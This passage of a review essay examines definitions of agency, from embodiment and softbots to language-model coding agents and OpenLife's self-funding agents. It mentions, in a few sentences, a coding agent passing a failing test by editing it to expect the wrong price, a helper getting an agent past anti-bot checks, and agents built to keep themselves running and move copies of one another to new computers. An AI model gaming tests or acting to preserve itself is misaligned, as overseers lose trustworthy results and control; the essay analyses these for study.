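Empowerment and survival can also conflict. Suppose a robot can stay in a room with two exits, or cross a bridge to a room with eight, with a one-in-ten chance of a fatal fall. Staying gives 1 bit of empowerment, while crossing gives 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 bits on average. A robot that maximized empowerment would cross, while one that prioritized survival would stay. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect the two goals to agree in general, and they may conflict less if the robot plans further ahead. But in this example, if the second room had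 enough exits, maximizing empowerment would always justify the risk of crossing.

The argument about care depends on how much the agents need one another. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention eldercare as a future use, but a frail person may be able to do little to help a robot survive. They suggest that an agent may come to include others in its model of itself if it can predict and coordinate with them. This is possible, but an agent could also use accurate predictions about someone to exploit them.

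Christov-Moore and colleagues don't make a body a condition of agency. They begin with an ordinary definition that covers virtual agents, then ask what embodiment adds. Their two conditions don't require a physical body either, since a program could meet them in a simulation that can damage it, if nobody will restore it afterward.

### Software as an environment

In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, Etzioni (1993) accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real-world environments, but denied that this meant building robots. Etzioni argued that software environments such as operating systems and databases are also real, because people use them and nobody designed them as a test for AI. Etzioni therefore called robotics "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research.

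Etzioni called such agents "softbots", short for software robots. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes one that used a Unix command line and the early Web. Its effectors included email and commands for transferring and manipulating files, and its sensors included search tools such as archie and gopher. If it moved a file, a later listing would show the change, so its actions affected what it later sensed.

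Etzioni gives two reasons to prefer softbots for research. They take less money, effort and expertise to build and test. They also avoid difficult problems with perception and movement that Etzioni considers peripheral and that take up robot builders' time. Work on the Unix softbot led instead to questions about how to plan with incomplete information and how to combine planning with acting.

The argument about cost is sound, but the argument about peripheral problems depends on the assumption that perception and movement are peripheral to intelligence, which Brooks denied. If he was right, a method that avoids them leaves out a central part of what it is meant to study. A softbot can be an agent without either argument, because it senses an environment it did not create, acts on it, and has to deal with the results. Anyone who still denies that it is an agent needs a reason why the physical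 body itself matters, and Brooks's argument from repeated sensing is not such a reason.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026) make a more general case in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define grounding as whatever gives symbols a consistent meaning by connecting them to something outside the symbols, and embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. They define an agent as something that senses and acts in a continuing loop and may be purely digital.

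They define intelligence as the possession of four properties, and argue that none of them requires a body.

| Property | What it requires | Example without a body |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | A ranking of states as better or worse, which comes from grounding | A digital agent with a sufficiently complex goal |
| Prediction | Neither grounding nor a body | Language models that predict text |
| Understanding causes | Acting in an environment with consistent rules and observing the results | Language models that use software tools |
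| Learning from experience | Grounded feedback and a way to improve | Programs that master chess and Go |

Their main example is a language-model agent that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It writes and sells small programs, keeps notes in files, and does more of whatever pays best. A cooperative person transfers money for it and gets it past checks meant to block bots, but contributes no ideas.

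Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that their conclusion depends on their definitions. They count setting new goals as part of human intelligence, not of intelligence in general, so a program that does only what people tell it to could be intelligent. Someone who thinks intelligence includes choosing one's own goals will reject the argument from the start. The example also gives the agent some use of a body, since a person does what it can't. This seems minor because most of the work takes place in software, but an example without a helper would be cleaner.

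One objection they consider is that computers are physical, so every program already has a body. They reply that a computation doesn't depend on the computer's physical form. This is too strong for real machines, which overheat and run out of memory. A simpler reply would be that if the hardware counts as a body, the payroll program has one too, so requiring a body would exclude no software.

Their treatment of survival is more doubtful. They describe it as one difficult, long-term goal among others, and think a digital agent could have an equally demanding one. But their example assumes that energy and computing power are abundant, so the agent never has to work to keep itself running. Froese, in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, says that a family of criticisms of AI comes down to one problem, which is how to design a system so that features of the world matter to the system itself, not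 only to its designer. Making the goal harder doesn't solve this problem, because a program with an extremely hard goal could still lose nothing by failing.

Giving the program a robot's body doesn't solve Froese's problem either, because a robot arm that drops a cup is no worse off. The problem is therefore a reason to care about needs, which living bodies have and most robots lack. How much this matters depends on whether an agent must have a stake in its goals, which is a much stronger requirement than having a physical body.

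### Two definitions from late 2026

Recent work in robotics mostly uses the body to distinguish types of agent. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, October 2026) defines a physical agent as a goal-directed, relatively autonomous unit that perceives physical conditions, acts through its embodiment, and uses feedback from the physical effects to adjust what it does next. A digital agent may also have goals, memory and plans, but it mainly changes information, for example by editing files.

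According to *Physical AI*, a robot may be only weakly agentic. A welding arm that repeats a fixed path may have very precise feedback control, but its engineers have decided nearly everything in advance. An arm that chooses its own grip, detects when the grip fails and tries another is more of an agent, even if its hardware is similar. The body can also be spread out, and the monograph applies the term "physical AI" to an adaptive traffic system with detectors and signals all over a city.

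Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, define an embodied agent by its parts:

*A* = (*F*, *H*, *B*)

*F* is a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that makes the important decisions. *H* is the harness, which includes the tools and the memory. *B* is the body, with its sensors, actuators and low-level controllers. The model may run in a distant data center and still belong to the agent. An agent without *B* is a "general agent", such as a coding agent.

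| System | Physical agent in *Physical AI*? | Embodied agent for Dong and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model driving a real robot arm | Yes | Yes |
| Language model driving a simulated humanoid | No; its actions have no direct physical effects | Yes; the body may be simulated |
| Can-collecting robot with a fixed two-line rule | Probably, with little autonomy | No; it has no foundation model |
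| Adaptive traffic system | Yes, if it chooses actions in pursuit of a goal | Only if a foundation model makes its decisions |
| Coding agent | No; it is a digital agent | No; it is a general agent |

The definitions differ because they serve different purposes. The first concerns what an action changes, which matters to people who worry about damage and injury. The second lists the parts that engineers might improve, and Dong and colleagues include the body in the agent because the agent can choose or redesign it. Neither is a general test of agency. A coding agent counts as an agent under both definitions, and the only thing it lacks under either is a body.

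### Can a model learn bodily skills without a body?

Language models learn mostly from text, images and work in software, so connecting one to a robot shows how much of this learning helps it control a body. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test from November 2026. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model practiced five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting, layouts and details.

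The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100. Success varied by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

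Results on real robots are similar. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which models controlled a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system built specifically to control robots, in an index kept by a company that sells robot evaluations.

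These results count against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1996 prediction, quoted by Ziemke, that a neural network with no sense of up and down or front and back was extremely unlikely to generalize as people do. Models that developed without a body of their own can now walk a humanoid through unfamiliar rooms. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes Brooks as saying that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics. The laundry results give this view some support, but the overall trend does not.

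The tests measure bodily skill, so they can't show whether a system without a body is an agent. A model that fails to load a dishwasher may still do well on a long software task, and a person who can't play the piano is still an agent. A perfect score would show only that the model could also act through a body.

It is also unclear how much of the skill developed without a body. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Such a controller has already learned how to move a body, so some of the skill comes from the controller. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* points out another limit, which is that a language model's thinking time and internet connection both add delays between commands.

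Dong and colleagues add that the published evaluations don't show whether the models were trained on robot data. If they were, they learned partly from other bodies' experience, and the transfer is less surprising. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with robot data and one without, and give both the same robot.

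## Applying the definitions to language-model agents

A coding agent has no physical body, and the definitions that AI companies and governments now use don't require one. They keep some conditions from 1990s definitions and drop others, and several also require the system to contain a language model.

### Current definitions

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically "just LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". It distinguishes them from workflows, in which programmers fix the path in advance instead of letting the model decide what to do next and which tools to use. Some of Anthropic's customers reserve the word "agent" for systems that work independently for long periods, while others apply it to workflows too.

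In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "agent" only for systems that run in a loop, planning how to make progress, acting with their tools, observing the outcome and repeating. They add that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation have such loops too, so an agent doesn't have to contain a language model.

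*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model and software that gives it tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The system may run with little or no human oversight. The request covers only systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves, and it excludes chatbots that don't act autonomously. NIST's *What is agentic AI?* also mentions learning from interactions. A page from NIST's cybersecurity center describes agents simply as software that autonomously performs tasks using data and algorithms, which would include the payroll program.

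The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, defines AI agents more fully in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs and contexts. It reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents. Wooldridge and Jennings required social ability of every agent, but under the OECD's definitions it distinguishes agentic AI from a single agent. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, cited in oneM2M's *Agentic AI*, requires much less. It requires an automated entity to sense and respond to its environment and act to achieve its goals, which a thermostat can do.

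Most of these definitions keep the loop of acting and observing, a goal, and limited supervision. None requires an agent to persist after its task or to be part of its environment. Anthropic's agents, for instance, often stop when the task is complete or after a set number of rounds. These omissions make sense given what the definitions are for. A security official cares about the lasting effects of an agent's actions, such as a deleted database, however briefly the agent ran.

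Engineers who build coding agents often use the formula agent = model + harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that a series of articles from the software company LangChain popularized it in early 2026. The formula doesn't specify what the harness includes. Dong and colleagues include the tools, the memory, and the software that decides when to call the model and when to stop. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) also includes the file system and the sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can run commands safely. It describes these as the "execution environment provided to the agent", so under the formula the same files are part of both the agent and its environment.

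### One bug, three boundaries

Suppose a shop's software includes a test that checks that a $10 discount on a $50 item gives a price of $40. The test fails because one line of code subtracts the discount twice, giving $30. A user asks a coding agent to fix the failing test.

The harness sends the model this request and a list of tools, and the model replies with a call to run the test. The harness runs the test, which fails because it expected 40 and got 30, and returns this result to the model. In its next three replies, the model calls tools to read the file that calculates discounts, replace the faulty line, and run the test again. This time the test passes, and the model writes a short message to the user. The harness has called the model five times and received four tool calls and one message.

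| | Model alone | Model and harness | Model, harness and workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Text containing the request, the list of tools and the record so far | The request and the results of four tool calls | The request |
| Actions | Tokens | Four tool calls and a message | Changed software and a message |
| Goal | Continue the text in a way that serves the request | Make the test pass | Give the user software that calculates discounts correctly |
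| Environment | Harness, files, test program and user | Files, test program and user | The user and anyone else who relies on the software |

If the agent is the model alone, a tool call is more text, and the files don't change until the harness carries out the call. If the agent includes the workspace, running a test is an internal event, like a person checking a sum in their head.

Moving the boundary also changes what counts as success. The agent could make the test pass by editing it to expect $30, which would achieve the goal in the middle column but not the one in the right column. NIST lists this kind of trick, "specification gaming", among the security risks of agents. Based on Kenton and colleagues' method, one could find out which goal an agent has by telling it that the test now passes whatever the code does, and seeing whether it still corrects the discount.

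NIST's condition about persistent changes also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The corrected line is a lasting change outside the system if the system is only the model and its harness. If the system also includes the workspace, nothing outside it changes until the shop installs the new software.

### What the older definitions imply

Under Russell and Norvig's definition, the system is an agent at all three boundaries, because one can always view its inputs as percepts and its outputs as actions. The clauses in Franklin and Graesser's definition are stricter.

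One definition requires an agent's output to affect its later input. A language model alone satisfies this literally, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, but so does a chatbot that writes a single reply. If the agent includes the harness, its edit changes the price in the second test from $30 to $40, so its output affects its later input. This meets even the stricter reading, which requires an agent to act in order to change what it senses, because the new result shows whether the edit worked. If the agent also includes the workspace, this loop is inside the system, and the system's output affects its later input only if the user returns with another request. From the outside, the system then resembles a payroll program that someone runs once a month.

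Franklin and Graesser also require an agent to continue over time, but the model retains nothing from one call to the next. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare it to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) holds that the harness turns such a model into an agent, partly by giving it a persistent state. The harness keeps the record of the job and sends it to the model at every call, so the two together continue until the job ends and then wait for the user.

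Engineers can easily remove this limit, just as they can put the payroll program in a loop. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform with a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent on a schedule, even if nobody has sent it a message.

The coding agent's agenda is like that of Franklin and Graesser's imaginary agent, whose only drive was to do whatever George told him. Training has given the model a tendency to carry out requests, and this guides its actions, so by their standard the agenda is its own. They thought such an agent would be useless, but coding agents are useful. Wooldridge and Jennings would also look for initiative. The agent shows some during the job, when it chooses which file to read without being told, but it doesn't look for bugs unless somebody has asked.

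The system also meets reinforcement learning's history-based definition wherever we draw the boundary between agent and environment. Reid and colleagues report that developers train such models with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. A passing test can therefore be a reward during training and an ordinary observation afterward.

Definitions based on explanation also favor calling the system an agent, for the same reason they favor calling AlphaGo one. "It is trying to make the test pass" is a short explanation, and we can use it to predict that the system will look for the discount code, change it and run the test again. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further, describing language agents that record their beliefs, desires and plans in files written in ordinary language. Anyone who attributes beliefs to a system because of those files has to count the files as part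 of the agent, since the model alone doesn't retain what they record.

### If the tools worked differently

Under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition, an agent is a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose an engineer changes the editing tool so that it adds the new line below the old one instead of replacing it. After the first edit, the code subtracts the discount three times and the test reports $20. A capable agent would probably reread the file, notice both lines and delete the old one.

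This alone doesn't show that the policy has changed. The same rule may have received a different input, as when a thermostat responds to a colder room. But suppose the agent also writes a note that the tool only adds lines, and the harness loads this note at the start of the next job. From then on, the agent deletes the old line whenever it adds a new one. Whether the coding agent passes the test depends on whether its notes belong to the agent or to the environment. If they belong to the agent, its policy has changed, but if they belong to the environment, a fixed policy has received a new observation.

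Real agents don't always adapt. When Anthropic built one to solve practical software problems, the model made mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the current directory, after the agent had changed directories. The designers changed the tool to require full paths, and the model then used it without errors. In this case the designers made the adaptation, as they do for a thermostat.

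### A chatbot reply and a scripted repair

The user could instead paste the faulty code into a chatbot and get back a corrected line. The chatbot would neither change the file nor see the test result, so it would only give advice, as the medical program MYCIN did.

Some definitions count chatbots as agents. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, observe that companies gradually train chatbots to win users' approval, so chatbots are already agents if an agent is something that learns to maximize a reward. A single call to a model can also meet the definition in Xia (2026), *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, which describes a language-model agent as a software component that takes in text and reasons its way to an output that serves an objective.

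A programmer could also write a fixed script that runs the test, sends the model the error and the file named in it, saves the model's new version of that file, and runs the test once more. The script would fix the discount as well as the coding agent does. But if the fault were in a different file from the one named in the error, the script would send the wrong file, whereas the agent could go on to look in other files.

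| | Chatbot reply | Fixed script | Coding agent with its harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its output affect its later input? | Only from one token to the next | Yes, in the second test | Yes, in the second test |
| What chooses the next step? | There is only one step | The programmer's script | The model |
| Does it persist? | Until the reply ends | Until the last step | Until the job ends, and longer if it keeps notes |
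| Would it adapt if its tools worked differently? | It has no tools | No | Often, though the reason depends on where its memory is |
| Does it maintain itself? | No | No | No |

If the script sends each failure back to the model and repeats until the test passes, Anthropic would still call it a workflow, because its list of workflows includes a pattern in which one model call produces an answer and another evaluates it, in a loop. Reid and colleagues say the loop separates an agent from a workflow, so the repeating script could reasonably be called an agent under their definition.

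Much of the practical benefit comes from the loop. Benthall and Clark point out that if each of four steps goes right 90% of the time, all four go right 0.9⁴ of the time, or about 66%. If the test catches every failure and the system can make one fresh attempt, its chance of success rises to 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.66, or about 88%. A script that repeats the steps gets the same benefit as an agent. Letting the model choose the steps helps when nobody knows in advance which ones the job will need. Anthropic's distinction is therefore useful, but it's a matter of degree, since people still choose the coding agent's tools and decide when it must stop.

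### The enactive assessment

Barandiaran and Almendros judge language models by the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set out in 2009, and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents. They mainly discuss ChatGPT, but also consider the memory, planning and tools that engineers add to turn a model into an agent.

A language model fails the individuality condition because people build it and keep it running. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard even to say which system to assess. It could be the text the model is processing, the network that processes it, or the underlying hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. Some agents alter themselves. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that builds up its own library of skills. But Voyager's program would still exist if it never added another skill, so adding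 skills doesn't maintain it.

The model fails the normativity condition because its standards come from outside, through the errors and rewards its developers used in training. Performing badly also doesn't threaten its existence. Barandiaran and Almendros add that models can find their own mistakes when asked, but don't notice them otherwise. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a language model needs an external signal to tell whether its output is successful.

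They think the model partly meets the interactional asymmetry condition. By itself, it only responds to prompts. But each token it writes changes what it will respond to next, and the added memory and tools strengthen this effect, so the model causes more of what happens. They therefore describe a language model as an automaton that can converse, a "library-that-talks". An automaton can carry out long sequences of operations without supervision, but it doesn't define its own identity or norms.

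Others are also reluctant to call language models agents. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object to a proposal that language models have knowledge of the world, partly because the proposal treats them as agents rather than as models. Maud van Lier concludes that language models aren't agents yet. She thinks they might become part of one if engineers combined the architecture of earlier simulated characters that stored memories and made daily plans with modules like those of Coscientist, an AI system for chemistry research.

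### Old definitions or new norms?

The opposing view is that these systems are a familiar kind of agent. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) considers a smart home in which one program coordinates agents for the thermostat, lighting and appliances. It finds nothing conceptually new in calling this arrangement "agentic", since researchers have studied multi-agent systems for decades. The same reasoning applies to the coding agent, which senses, acts, pursues a goal and checks the results, as the definitions of the 1990s required.

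Barandiaran and Almendros also present, and reject, a philosophical argument that language models are agents. On a computational view of the mind, agency depends on drawing inferences from representations of the world. A person who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella has made such an inference. A language model can make the same inference from the same text, and it can tell someone to take the umbrella, though it can't pick it up itself. They reply that an output isn't automatically an action. They think purpose distinguishes reaching for a bicycle, which is an action, from being pushed into one by the wind, which isn't.

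This reply is more convincing about a single output than about the whole repair. The coding agent edits the discount code, runs the test and would try something else if the test failed, so its actions are organized around a result, unlike a gust of wind. Barandiaran and Almendros partly accept this, since they describe the models' operations as structured by purposes found in human text, but they deny that these purposes are the models' own.

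Some criticisms of language-model agents depend on whether the agent is the model alone or also includes its harness and workspace. The model has no memory between calls, but the model and harness together do. The model can't tell by itself whether its edit worked, but a system that includes the workspace can run a test to find out without outside help. An animal also relies on signals from outside its brain when it uses its senses to find out whether it has caught its prey, and this doesn't disqualify it as an autonomous agent.

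The criticism about norms applies whichever of the three boundaries we choose. If the repair fails, the model's parameters, the harness and the files remain intact, and only the user is worse off. As with the payroll program, the company that runs the system is a better candidate for a self-maintaining agent.

The two sides can therefore agree on nearly everything the coding agent does and still disagree about whether an agent's goal must come from its own need to persist. The coding agent has considerable autonomy in the software sense and none in the biological sense. Franklin and Graesser allowed designers to supply goals. That seems the better rule for classifying software, because it distinguishes the coding agent from the chatbot reply, while the stricter rule excludes both.

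### Language models that have to earn their keep

Masumori and colleagues accept the stricter rule and call what coding agents do "sophisticated automation, not autonomy". They tried to build something closer to an autonomous agent by running six language-model agents that had no assigned task and had to fund their own operation. Each model call reduced an agent's budget, and an agent that used up its budget counted as dead.

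Each agent started with $600, but none earned enough to keep running, so Masumori and colleagues began paying an allowance of $15 a day. After about twelve weeks, one agent sold a book of its essays for $5. The researchers attribute the failure partly to the many websites that require a phone number or block automated users. They also found that a model that is good at solving assigned problems is much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it running.

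Even a profitable agent probably would not have had norms of its own. The platform's original instructions told each agent that it had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. After the researchers removed this and described the agents as artificial life, the agents' spontaneous activity rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new instructions from anything that emerged without them. Hamidi and Deacon would presumably call these norms borrowed. The need for money was partly real, though, because somebody has to pay for the computing regardless of the instructions.

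Enactive theorists disagree about what autonomy requires. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes a strict view, which ties autonomy to metabolism, from a more permissive one, which allows artificial forms of self-maintenance. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) takes a permissive approach and looks for engineered versions of embodiment, participation in language and precariousness (a risk to the system's continued existence). It finds that persistent personal assistants have only participation in language.

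On a permissive view, the most promising part of the OpenLife experiment may be a protocol the agents built to rescue one another. If the computer hosting one agent fails, the others must agree that the agent is dead before an encrypted copy of it can move to another computer. This resembles the pair of programs that restart each other. If the agents could also pay for the new computer, it would be fair to say that they maintain themselves, though as a group rather than individually.
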